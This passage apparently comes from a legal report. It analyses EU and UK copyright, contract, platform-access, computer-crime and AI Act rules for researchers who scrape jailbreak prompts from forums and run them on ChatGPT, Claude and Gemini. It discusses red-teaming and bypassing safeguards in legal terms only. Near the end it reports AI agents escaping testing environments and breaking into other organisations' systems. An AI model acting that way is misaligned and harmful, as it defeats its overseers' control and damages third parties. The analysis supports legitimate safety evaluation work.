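### Is testing a chatbot text and data mining?

Both exceptions apply only to text and data mining, which Article 2 of the directive defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Collecting, sorting and labelling jailbreaks fits this definition fairly well. According to Mondaq, the Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale scraping and indexing as mining. It is less clear whether sending the prompts to a chatbot fits the definition.

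The best argument that adversarial testing counts as text and data mining is that the definition is broad. An evaluation script sends thousands of prompts, another program scores the replies, and the team learns which kinds of jailbreak succeed. This automatically produces new information, including correlations between a prompt's wording and its success. The Hamburg appeal court accepted a much simpler analysis as mining, one that checked whether a single picture matched its description. Checking whether one prompt gets past a safeguard looks similar.

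But LAION's software analysed the pictures and their descriptions, whereas an evaluator mainly wants to learn about the chatbot, like an engineer who plays a song to test a loudspeaker. The evaluator also uses each jailbreak for the purpose its author intended, and a copyright exception for analysing texts doesn't obviously cover that. The Munich court distinguished preparing data from training on it, which could support a similar line between building a corpus of jailbreaks and running them on a chatbot.

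No court appears to have decided whether testing AI models with collected prompts counts as text and data mining, and the answer may depend on the study. Research into which features make jailbreaks succeed analyses the prompts themselves, so there is a good argument that it counts as mining. The argument is weaker for a product test that reports a single pass rate for each chatbot. An evaluator can strengthen its case by planning from the start to study the prompts as well as the models, and by recording that aim in its research plan.

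If a court decided that testing isn't text and data mining, some national research exceptions might still help. German law, for example, lets non-commercial researchers copy up to 15% of a work, or all of a short one, for a limited group of people to use in their own research. Many jailbreaks are short enough to copy in full. The start-up would probably have to use prompts that nobody owns, get permission or write its own.

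### Lawful access to the chat server

The forum satisfies the lawful access requirement because anyone may read it. Under the directive's recitals, lawful access covers material that is freely available online or that a person can reach through a subscription or other contract.

The chat server requires a login, so whether the team's access is lawful depends on how it got in. Access is lawful if a moderator gives a researcher an account after hearing about the project. Its lawfulness is very doubtful if the researcher uses somebody else's password or gets past a technical block. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar takes the same approach to AI training: he excludes obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, and does not allow developers to circumvent technical protection.

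The difficult case is a researcher who joins a server with a valid invitation, says nothing about the study and copies posts automatically. The server's owner could argue that membership lets people read and take part in conversations, but not copy the archive. The researcher could reply that access is lawful if the owner let them in, and that the exception permits mining, which is a separate act.

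The researcher's argument is stronger for a university. If breaking a ban on scraping made access unlawful, any website could opt out of Article 3 by banning scraping in its terms, even though the article allows no opt-out. Whether those terms bind the university as a contract is a separate question. The argument fails if the researcher obtained the invitation by lying about who they were, because the owner never agreed to admit the person who joined.

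A start-up faces a further difficulty with posts behind a login, which may not count as publicly available online. The requirement for a machine-readable opt-out applies only to publicly available content. For other content, the recitals let rightholders reserve their rights by contract or by a simple declaration. A rule pinned to the top of the server, or a poster's own request not to copy a prompt, could therefore be enough. Shen and colleagues found posters asking others to keep prompts off public platforms. Those posters may have come close to making such a declaration, although they were objecting to publication and not specifically to mining.

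### The British exception

Section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, added in 2014, provides an exception for non-commercial text and data analysis. Users must acknowledge the source unless this is impractical. Rightsholders cannot opt out, so a London university or an unpaid hobbyist could copy the forum's posts despite its robots.txt file.

In the UK, section 29A covers copyright but not the database right, which has its own, narrower research exception. Passing a copy to someone else without the copyright owner's permission also infringes copyright. This rule seems aimed at dataset sharing, but it arguably also applies when a researcher sends a scraped jailbreak prompt to a commercial chatbot, because the company that runs the chatbot receives a copy. A court might reject this literal reading because it would make much online analysis impossible. A cautious team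 could avoid the problem by running protected prompts only on models installed on its own computers, but it could not then test most commercial chatbots.

If a forum has not objected to mining, in a robots.txt file or elsewhere, a start-up in Amsterdam could rely on Article 4, but a competitor in London would need a licence or some other exception.

### The Commission's consultation

A 2001 EU directive lets member states allow non-commercial uses of protected works for scientific research, but they don't have to adopt this exception and can make it narrower. A use permitted in one country can therefore infringe copyright in another. Wyber notes that the Commission is consulting on a harmonised copyright exception for research.

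A common exception would help evaluators most if it covered using a text in an experiment, because they would no longer have to show that testing a chatbot is text and data mining. The exception's effect would also depend on whether it covered only research organisations or anyone doing non-commercial research.

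## Terms of service of scraped platforms and tested AI systems

A copyright exception lets a team copy a post without its author's permission, but it doesn't always override a contract that forbids copying. The invented team may be bound by several such contracts, because it joined a chat server, read a forum that may have terms of use, and opened accounts with three AI companies to run the prompts. EU law limits what a website can forbid researchers to do, but it sets few comparable limits on an AI company's rules for its own chatbot.

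### When a site's terms bind a visitor

National contract law determines whether a visitor has agreed to a site's terms. Visitors accept click-through terms by ticking a box or pressing a button. Browsewrap terms are available through a link and are meant to apply to anyone who uses the site.

Click-through terms are usually binding. In *El Majdoub* (2015), a case between car dealers over an online sale, the Court of Justice held that clicking to accept terms can be a valid way to agree on which court will hear disputes, if the buyer could print and save the terms first. The ruling covers only that type of clause, but a team that clicked "I agree" would struggle to argue that it hadn't accepted the other terms.

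According to Oh and colleagues, the enforceability of browsewrap terms depends on whether users had adequate notice of them. In 2010 the Irish High Court held that a company scraping Ryanair's website had accepted the airline's terms by using the site, because the link to them was plainly visible. A court might be less willing to bind someone who visited once and never saw the link. An operator can remove doubt about notice by sending its terms to the scraper.

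Anyone can read the invented forum without an account, so it is uncertain whether the team has a contract with its owner. The robots.txt file doesn't create one, because nobody accepts it. A contract is more likely if a researcher registers to use the search function and clicks to accept the terms. If the researcher did this for work, the terms may also bind the employer.

### *Ryanair v PR Aviation*

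A contract can restrict the use of data that no intellectual property right protects. The Court of Justice of the EU established this in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation ran a flight-comparison site that automatically collected fares from Ryanair's website and charged customers a commission for bookings. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes without a licence.

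The appeal court in Amsterdam found no substantial investment that would give Ryanair a database right, and the Dutch Supreme Court thought the data was not original enough for copyright. That left Ryanair with its contract claim. In its defence, PR Aviation relied on the Database Directive, which gives lawful users some rights that no contract can remove, including the right to take insubstantial parts of a database for any purpose.

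The Court held that those rights exist only where copyright or the database right protects the database. The owner of an unprotected database may therefore restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. PR Aviation objected that this would leave owners of protected databases worse off than owners of unprotected ones. The Court replied that legal protection applies automatically, without a contract. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it.

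Under the ruling, a start-up that has clicked to accept the forum's terms could weaken its defence to a contract claim by arguing that the forum has no database right because it made no substantial investment. If that argument succeeded, the forum's owner couldn't sue for infringement of the right but would be freer to enforce a contractual ban. If the forum does have the right, its terms can't stop a lawful user from taking an insubstantial part, which 12,000 posts out of two million probably are. The start-up would still need an answer to the users' copyright in individual posts.

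### The research exception and contrary terms

The 2019 Copyright Directive protects research organisations from some of these contracts. Article 7(1) makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with Articles 3, 5 or 6. This covers the research exception for text and data mining in Article 3, but not the general exception in Article 4.

A qualifying university can therefore mine a site for research even if it clicked to accept terms that ban mining, but a start-up that accepted the same terms is bound by them. Those terms may still matter when the site's copyright opt-out fails, as it did in the LAION case, because a contractual ban doesn't have to be machine-readable to bind someone who accepted it.

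Article 7(1) makes terms unenforceable only where they conflict with the research exception. It doesn't affect a clause against republishing posts, because Article 3 gives no right to republish them. The copyright advocacy group Communia's *TL;DR Article 7 Contractual and Technological Override* points out that users may not remove technical protection measures even when those measures block a lawful use. The directive also doesn't oblige a platform to give a researcher an account. It is unsettled whether closing an account because of research mining amounts to enforcing an unenforceable term.

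*Ryanair* may also let a forum enforce a contractual ban on copying against a university when the material has neither copyright nor database right. Article 3 is an exception to those rights, so the forum could argue that it doesn't override the ban where neither right exists. A one-line prompt usually has no copyright, and a small forum may have no database right. If the argument succeeded, a university could copy an elaborate jailbreak script but not a banal request. A court would have good reason to avoid that result, though *Ryanair* accepted a similar oddity.

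In the UK, section 29A makes contract terms unenforceable if they prevent the non-commercial text and data analysis it allows. This protects an unaffiliated hobbyist in London, but a hobbyist in Amsterdam who relies on Article 4 has no equivalent protection.

### What Reddit and Discord prohibit

Shen and colleagues collected prompts from Reddit and Discord. According to Oh and colleagues, writing in 2025, anyone could view most Reddit posts, but the site's browsewrap User Agreement banned third parties from scraping or redistributing them without permission. Reddit's robots.txt file also disallowed all crawlers. Researchers were meant to use the Data API, which lets software request posts, after expressly accepting further terms.

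The API is therefore the clearest way to get permission, but using it also gives Reddit a firmer contract than it has with someone who only browses. The API has practical limits too. Oh and colleagues report that Reddit's academic guidelines allow 100 queries a minute, and that restrictions prevent studies from reaching back more than six months. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an assessment of the platform's data access, requested every post containing "brexit" and received only a subset. An evaluator using the API could miss jailbreaks without knowing it.

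A separate programme, Reddit for Research, gives academic researchers access for non-commercial work. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes plans for a system that would let them analyse posts while protecting users' privacy. Such a system could suit a university studying how jailbreaks spread, but it may be less useful to an evaluator that needs to export exact prompts and run them on a chatbot.

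Discord (2026) updated its terms on 23 November, effective 15 December. The new version prohibits "scraping our services without our written consent", by crawler or any other automatic means. It also prohibits "selling, licensing, or otherwise commercializing content or data obtained from our services". Anyone who uses Discord agrees to the terms, and anyone using it for an employer confirms that they have authority to bind that employer.

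Consent to scraping has to come from Discord. A server's moderators control who joins and can add their own rules, so their invitation helps to show lawful access, but nothing in Discord's terms lets them waive the scraping ban. Permission from the people who wrote the posts doesn't remove the ban either. Oh and colleagues give the example of New York University's Ad Observer project, whose volunteers agreed to share the adverts they saw on Facebook. Meta closed the researchers' accounts anyway, citing its terms.

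Discord's clause on redistribution does not ban all sharing. Giving a few evaluators a free private copy of the posts may not count as commercialising them. Publishing the posts under an open licence is riskier, because the clause mentions licensing separately from selling.

| Builder | Scraping Reddit | Scraping Discord | Redistributing posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public university | Ban unenforceable against research mining | Same, if it joined honestly | Terms still apply |
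| Non-profit evaluator | Same as a university if it is a research organisation | Same as a university if it is a research organisation | Terms still apply |
| Start-up | Needs permission, if the terms bind it | Needs Discord's written consent | Needs permission from Reddit, and from Discord for commercial use |

Californian law governs Discord's terms, which makes the university's position less certain. The terms require users in the US and Canada to go to arbitration, and send disputes that can't be arbitrated to courts in Delaware. EU consumers can use the courts in Amsterdam or at home, but a university or start-up doing its ordinary work isn't a consumer. A court in the EU might apply Article 7(1) despite the choice of Californian law, but an American court would be less likely to do so.

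### Access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some researchers a right to data from the largest online services, regardless of the services' terms. The Commission designates services as very large online platforms or search engines once they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 40 provides two kinds of access.

Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask the service for data already public on its site. They may work for a non-profit body that isn't a research organisation. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, protect the data, and request only the data they need.

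Vetted researchers can also request non-public data, such as internal records. They apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, which sends the service a formal request if it approves them. They must belong to a research organisation as copyright law defines it and must publish their results free of charge.

Both kinds of access are for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health or children. Vetted researchers may also assess what a service does to reduce such risks. A start-up testing chatbots for a client wouldn't qualify for either. A non-profit evaluator might qualify for public data, but a grant from OpenAI would raise questions about its independence if it wanted to study ChatGPT.

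The European Commission (2026) keeps a list of designated services. On 6 November it contained two services that matter for the invented corpus.

| Service | Designation |
|---|---|
| Reddit | Very large online platform since 31 August 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Very large online search engine since 31 August 2026 |
| X | Very large online platform since April 2023 |
| Discord | Not designated |
| Claude | Not designated |
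| Gemini | Not designated, although Google Search is |

Reddit and ChatGPT have until January 2027 to comply with the DSA's additional duties, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Researchers therefore can't rely on Article 40 to get data from either service before then.

### The decision against X

The Commission's most important interpretation of Article 40 came in its decision against X on 5 December 2025. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on access to public data. X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly, and restricted how much data researchers could get and for how long. Its terms also prohibited them from collecting data independently.

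The last finding matters most for scrapers. In *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, Digital Watch interprets the decision as confirming that platforms can't use contracts to ban scraping by qualified researchers, or reject them because of their affiliation or location. The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk". In July 2026 it accepted a plan under which X would stop using its terms to bar eligible researchers from scraping public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

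X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) announced that the American government had applied to support them. The decision remains in force unless the court suspends or annuls it. It is addressed only to X, but Reddit can expect the Commission to interpret the same article the same way.

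A study of how Reddit users share jailbreaks would fit Article 40 fairly well if it examined a risk such as the spread of instructions for crime. The invented team has a harder case because it wants to measure three chatbots and uses the forum only as a source of prompts. A platform could object that any risk under study comes from someone else's product. The team could answer that systemic risks include those that arise from how people use a platform, and that people use this one to distribute jailbreaks. The X decision makes that argument more promising but doesn't settle it.

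The link to systemic risk is easier to show for ChatGPT, but the data are harder to get. Most conversations take place in private accounts, so they aren't public data, though those that users have published through share links might be. A vetted researcher could ask for internal records of how often safeguards fail. Article 40 is about access to data, so neither route clearly permits attacking the chatbot. If the other two chatbots in the invented study were Claude and Gemini, they wouldn't be covered.

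### The AI companies' rules

An evaluator that tests a commercial chatbot normally needs an account, and so accepts the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaching an AI company's usage policy also breaches those terms. The company can respond by closing the account or taking legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by several of the same researchers, reviewed the policies and practices of seven leading developers and found that none comprehensively protected outside testers.

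In late 2025, the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restricted jailbreaking, but they left different amounts of room for research.

| Company | Bypassing safeguards | Training models on replies | Room for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prohibited, as was unsolicited safety testing | Prohibited for models that compete with OpenAI | Testing arranged with the company |
| Anthropic | Prohibited without authorisation if meant to produce harmful output | Prohibited for AI models generally without authorisation | Prior authorisation |
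| Google | Prohibited, including manipulating a model into breaking policy | Prohibited for competing models under its developer terms | Google could make exceptions for scientific or educational work |

The companies revise these rules often, so an evaluator should save the version in force when it begins testing. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing most closely described what an independent evaluator does. Anthropic's ban depended on the purpose of the prompt, but it would usually have covered an evaluator trying to make Claude answer harmful requests. An evaluator couldn't be sure in advance that Google's seemingly generous exception would cover it, because Google decided when to apply the exception.

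A university has no obvious advantage over a start-up when an AI company's terms ban jailbreaking. Article 7(1) of the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market overrides terms that conflict with certain exceptions to copyright or the database right, but a company that bans jailbreaking is restricting how customers use its service, and usually isn't alleging that they copied its protected works. Even if a court decided that prompting a chatbot counts as text and data mining, it might not accept that the exception gives researchers a right to use the chatbot in a prohibited way.

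The limits on training matter if a team wants to build a jailbreak filter from its 30,000 replies. A commercial filter might count as competition even though it isn't a chatbot, because AI companies sell safety tools too. Under Anthropic's broader rule, a team would have needed authorisation to train even a non-competing filter on Claude's replies. It could avoid the problem by training only on prompts and labels that its own staff wrote.

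An evaluator can also download a model's weights and test it on its own computers. No company can then suspend the evaluator's account, though the model's licence may restrict what the evaluator does. Such tests may help the evaluator choose which jailbreaks to study, but they can't show how well ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini resists them.

### Suspension and contract claims

Suspension is the easiest sanction for a company to use, because it requires no court order. Discord can close an account for any reason, with or without notice, subject to applicable law. Users in the EU have six months to appeal to Discord and may also be able to use an independent dispute body under the DSA. For a chatbot evaluator, a suspension mid-study can be worse than a small fine, because it may leave one model's results incomplete. The evaluator can also lose access to a tool it uses for other work.

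A lawsuit takes more effort, and the company must prove a binding contract and a breach. To win damages, it would usually also have to show a loss, which is difficult if the evaluator paid for its queries and caused no outage. A court order to stop testing or delete data is a more realistic threat than damages. Discord's terms make users responsible for claims and reasonable legal costs related to their breaches, although a European court might not enforce that clause in full.

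TechRadar's *Spy.pet data harvester taken down by Discord* reports that Spy.pet offered billions of scraped Discord messages for sale until Discord took the site offline. Discord banned accounts linked to the site and said it was considering legal action. A university that keeps a few thousand posts for research is a much less attractive target, but the scraping clause doesn't distinguish between the two.

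### When testing or scraping could be a crime

Breaking a website's terms isn't, by itself, the offence of illegal access under EU law. Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to criminalise intentional access to an information system "without right", at least where the person breaches a security measure and the case isn't minor. Recital 17 adds that breaking terms of service shouldn't lead to criminal liability if it is the only reason the access was unauthorised.

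Scraping a public forum against its terms therefore falls outside the directive's offence of illegal access, but logging in to the chat server with a stolen password could well fall within it. Using a valid invitation while hiding the study is closer to scraping, unless national law treats the deception as part of the offence. The directive also covers intentionally and seriously disrupting a system, so a team that knowingly floods a forum with requests could commit a separate offence. Sending 30,000 prompts to commercial chatbots within their usage limits would normally fall far short of serious disruption.

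It is less clear whether jailbreaking a chatbot breaches a security measure. The better reading is that getting a model to write a forbidden text isn't illegal access, because the evaluator already has permission to use the chatbot and the safeguard controls what the model writes, not who may enter the system. However, a prosecutor could point out that the purpose of a jailbreak is to get past a safeguard. The answer could also change if a prompt made an AI agent reveal another customer's files or run commands on a server that the evaluator had no right to use.

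National laws can go further than the directive, and the differences matter:

- **Germany:** The offence requires someone to overcome protection against access, but the protection can be weak. In 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer who had opened a company's database with a password stored unencrypted in its software.
- **France:** Fraudulently entering or remaining in a system is enough, even without a security breach. In 2015 the highest criminal court upheld the conviction of a blogger who had found a public agency's documents through Google and stayed on the site after realising that access should have required a login.
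- **The Netherlands:** Unlawful entry includes gaining access by assuming a false identity. A researcher who lies to get into a closed server therefore takes a greater risk there.
- **United Kingdom:** The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers knowingly unauthorised access and doesn't require anyone to overcome a security measure. The directive's recital no longer guides its interpretation.

Denmark isn't bound by the directive and has its own computer-crime law. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for security vulnerabilities without permission, provided that they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find. The Belgian rules would suit an evaluator whose prompt exposes another customer's files, but they probably don't cover one who merely gets a chatbot to write something its developer told it to refuse.

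## The AI Act: research exemption, testing duties and sandboxes

A team that only collects and publishes jailbreak prompts has almost no duties under the AI Act, because a set of prompts is neither an AI system nor an AI model. Most duties fall on providers, which develop a system or model and put it on the market or into use under their own name. Deployers, which use an AI system in their work, have fewer duties, and importers and distributors also have some. The Act affects evaluators mainly because it requires certain developers to look for the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit.

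Selling a product can create duties under the AI Act. The Act treats some uses of AI as especially sensitive, such as hiring and access to public benefits, and classes systems for those uses as high-risk. From December 2027, a company that supplies tools, components or services for many of these systems must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. A start-up that sells a jailbreak filter to the maker of a hiring tool would probably need such an agreement, but a team that gives the filter away under an open-source licence normally wouldn't.

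### When an evaluator counts as a deployer

A team that runs prompts on ChatGPT for work is arguably a deployer of ChatGPT. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but most of their other duties concern high-risk systems, not ordinary chatbots.

The exception is a pair of bans in the AI omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Nobody may use an AI system for the purpose of producing realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or for producing child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals, the bans cover deployers who circumvent a system's safeguards to do so, for example by jailbreaking it. The ban on intimate images takes effect in December 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

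Under Recital 13, the ban on abuse material shouldn't prevent legitimate red-teaming and evaluation to check a system's compliance, where national law provides a "without right" defence for people with a lawful reason to handle such material. Evaluators therefore need to confirm that their own country's law protects them before running such tests. The recital doesn't mention testing under the ban on intimate images of adults, but evaluators can stay outside that ban by using pictures of adults who have given explicit consent. Both bans concern images, video, audio and similar material, so they will rarely affect a team that runs text prompts on text-only chatbots.

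### The two research exemptions

Under Article 2(6), the AI Act doesn't apply to an AI system or model, or to its output, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which its maker specifically developed it and put it into service. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. This second exemption also covers commercial product development, but not testing in real-world conditions.

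Both exemptions depend on the AI system involved, so the same rules apply to a chatbot when a researcher tests it. Recital 25 states that AI systems outside the exemptions remain subject to the Act even when people use them for research. OpenAI therefore keeps its duties for ChatGPT when a university runs adversarial tests on it. The university doesn't need an exemption, because the Act doesn't prohibit such tests.

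The exemptions matter when a team builds its own AI, such as a filter that detects jailbreaks or a model that generates new ones.

| AI in the project | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial chatbot under test | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, because the chatbot is on the market |
| University's filter, used only in its own study | Applies | Applies until the filter enters service |
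| Start-up's filter before launch | Doesn't apply, because the filter is a future product | Applies, except to real-world testing |
| Filter released with a research paper | Disputed | Stops applying if release puts the filter on the market |

Pistillo (2025) reads Article 2(6) narrowly in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Pistillo, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that the words "specifically" and "sole" limit the exemption to AI that its maker built and deployed only for scientific research. A filter that a company uses both in a study and to protect its customers would not qualify. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which associates it with small quantities and controlled conditions. A closed laboratory study of jailbreaks would fit that description well.

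Pistillo also points out an ambiguity that affects many evaluators. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models". A university might build an attack tool purely for research, but base it on a general-purpose model that a company released for all kinds of uses. The word "or" could mean that the tool is exempt even though the model isn't, but no court has decided the point.

Companies might label commercial work as research to avoid the Act's costs, which is a good reason not to read the exemption too generously. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes this tactic and compares it to Japan's use of a scientific exemption from whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. A narrow reading makes the tactic harder, but it also denies the exemption to researchers who share their work.

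### Releasing a safety filter with a paper

Machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to publish code and models so that others can check their results. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that researchers who do so may lose the exemption in Article 2(6). That article mentions putting a system into service (its first use by its maker or by someone the maker supplies directly) but not placing it on the market. Uploading a filter to a public repository could count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free.

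The main objection is that the Act defines making something available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". Under EU guidance on product law, whether a supply is commercial depends on the case, including how regularly someone supplies the product and why. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists generally don't count. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act also protects fundamental rights and binds public bodies, so "commercial" should cover professional activity in general.

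That reply depends on a very broad reading of the word. A university that uploads one filter with a paper doesn't look like a business, even though its staff are professionals. A start-up that releases a free filter to attract customers for a paid version is in a much weaker position. But Wernick and Meding are right that the text leaves the question open, so a cautious university lawyer may advise against publishing.

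Losing the exemption would have few consequences for most jailbreak filters, because the Act's heavy duties apply to high-risk systems and general-purpose AI models. A filter that only labels prompts as safe or unsafe is normally neither. It could be high-risk if its maker intended it to prevent physical harm, for example in the control system of a power grid. The Act also exempts most AI systems that are not high-risk if they are released under free and open-source licences.

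A model that writes jailbreaks needs more care, because it generates text and may be able to do many other tasks. Researchers usually make one by fine-tuning an existing general-purpose model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 12,000 posts would use a tiny fraction of that.

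Wernick and Meding suggest publishing a model's weights without a user interface, since the high-risk rules apply to systems and not to models alone. A demonstration page on a website would undo that precaution. They also suggest stating that the release is for research only, but question how much protection a disclaimer or licence gives. They put the chance that the Act influences research above 50%, but think enforcers are unlikely to prioritise research organisations. Even a small influence would satisfy that prediction, and their evidence for it is mostly an analogy with the GDPR's effects on medicine and data science.

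According to Wernick and Meding, the Commission acknowledged in late 2025 that researchers need guidelines on both exemptions, but its main concern was medical AI.

### Adversarial testing under Article 55

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

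Jailbreaking is an obvious method for this testing, but the Act doesn't prescribe a corpus, a number of prompts or a maximum success rate. It also doesn't specify who must do the testing. Recital 114 mentions both internal and independent external testing, "as appropriate", so Article 55 doesn't give outside evaluators a right to test.

The duty to test also does not excuse a developer from other laws when it collects jailbreaks. Under Article 2(7), as amended by the omnibus, the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected except for two of the Act's provisions, on bias detection and on sandboxes. A developer that scrapes the invented forum for its Article 55 tests still needs a legal basis under the GDPR and either a copyright exception or permission.

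### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and according to a recital of the omnibus, codes of practice have limited legal effect. Providers can still rely on the Code to show compliance, because the Commission has assessed it as adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused to.

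The Code's chapter on safety and security lists red-teaming among the methods for evaluating a model, and requires safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. Signatories must also have qualified independent external evaluators assess the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or they search early enough and can't find anyone suitable. A company that sets its requirements for evaluators too high could use the second exception to avoid external evaluation, although it must then take the extra uncertainty into account.

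After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not train on evaluators' inputs or the model's replies without permission.

The same measure contains a safe harbour, a promise that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account suspension. Signatories agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the findings. The evaluators must meet five conditions:

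- They don't deliberately disrupt the model's availability.
- They don't deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and they limit and delete any they come across.
- They don't use their access for activities that seriously endanger public safety.
- They don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others.
- They follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which normally can't hold up publication for more than 30 business days.

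This is better protection than the companies' ordinary terms of service offered in late 2025, but fewer people can use it. The promise refers to "the" independent external evaluators, which most naturally means those the company has given access under the measure. A non-profit that starts jailbreaking from a normal account can't rely on the promise, and neither can an evaluator whose application is rejected, although the published criteria would help it challenge the decision.

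Evaluators' claim to access also depends on what they are testing. The Code concentrates on four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. A test of whether a chatbot helps people write malware therefore supports a reasonable claim to access, but the claim is weaker for a study of whether it will insult a named politician.

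Even a successful applicant gets a promise only from the AI company, not from the forum's owner, the people who wrote the posts or the data protection authorities. It is also doubtful whether an evaluator could enforce the promise in court, since the Code is a commitment by companies to a method of complying with the Act. A written access agreement that repeats the promise would be safer.

### Evaluations by the Commission

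Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose AI model and can require the provider to give access through an API or other technical means, including to source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A ban on jailbreaking in the provider's ordinary terms would therefore pose little legal risk to an expert appointed by the Commission.

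The independence requirement could rule out some of the best-qualified candidates. Experts must have no compromising ties to AI providers, so a start-up that sells red-teaming to OpenAI is a poor choice to evaluate OpenAI's models. A non-profit with grants from several developers would also face questions about its independence. A public university can show its independence most easily, as long as the researchers involved don't also consult for the companies.

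The omnibus gives the AI Office similar powers over many complete AI systems. This matters for jailbreaks because testing a model alone would miss the filters and instructions that a chatbot usually adds. The AI Office supervises a chatbot if the same company, or group of companies, makes both the chatbot and its model, which generally covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It can order a company to provide access to the system, and it can appoint outside experts and auditors to help.

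None of this allows evaluators to start an investigation themselves. They can complain to the AI Office or send it their results, and their jailbreak corpus might be useful evidence. An appointment wouldn't legalise a corpus they had collected unlawfully.

### The dispute over OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first major case could show how far the research exemptions protect developers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only asked the companies for information and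 is assessing their replies.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Legal experts had already questioned that view in October because the incidents happened during tests.

The companies' best argument is the research exemption in Article 2(8), if the models involved weren't yet on the market or in service. The Commission could answer that the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing. But the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company seems to have intended its agents to leave the test environment.

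Article 55 duties arguably begin before release. Pistillo notes that, under the Code of Practice, signatories should assess systemic risks throughout a model's life cycle, including during development. Pistillo also argues that a company puts an AI system into service when it makes it available to its own staff, after which the exemption in Article 2(8) no longer applies. However, the Code can't override an exemption in the Act, and Pistillo describes the status of internal use as an open question.

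The outcome will matter little to a university that jailbreaks released chatbots, but more to evaluators who test models before release. If the Act doesn't apply before release, developers have less legal reason to allow outside testing at that stage.

### Who can use a regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which a provider develops and tests an AI system with an authority's guidance. Articles 57 and 58 open sandboxes to providers and prospective providers of innovative AI systems, who may apply together with partners. Participation is voluntary, takes place before the system goes on the market, lasts for a limited time and follows a plan agreed with the authority.

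The main attraction of a sandbox is relief from fines. A participant that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't get an administrative fine for breaching the AI Act. The same applies to other laws, including the GDPR, if the authority responsible for them actively supervised the project and gave guidance. The participant remains liable for any damage it causes. A sandbox doesn't protect against copyright claims, because rightholders bring those, not regulators.

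This scheme is a poor fit for the invented study, in which the team tests three chatbots that other companies have already released. The team isn't the provider of these chatbots and isn't developing a product of its own. It could qualify with a different project, such as a jailbreak filter that it plans to release.

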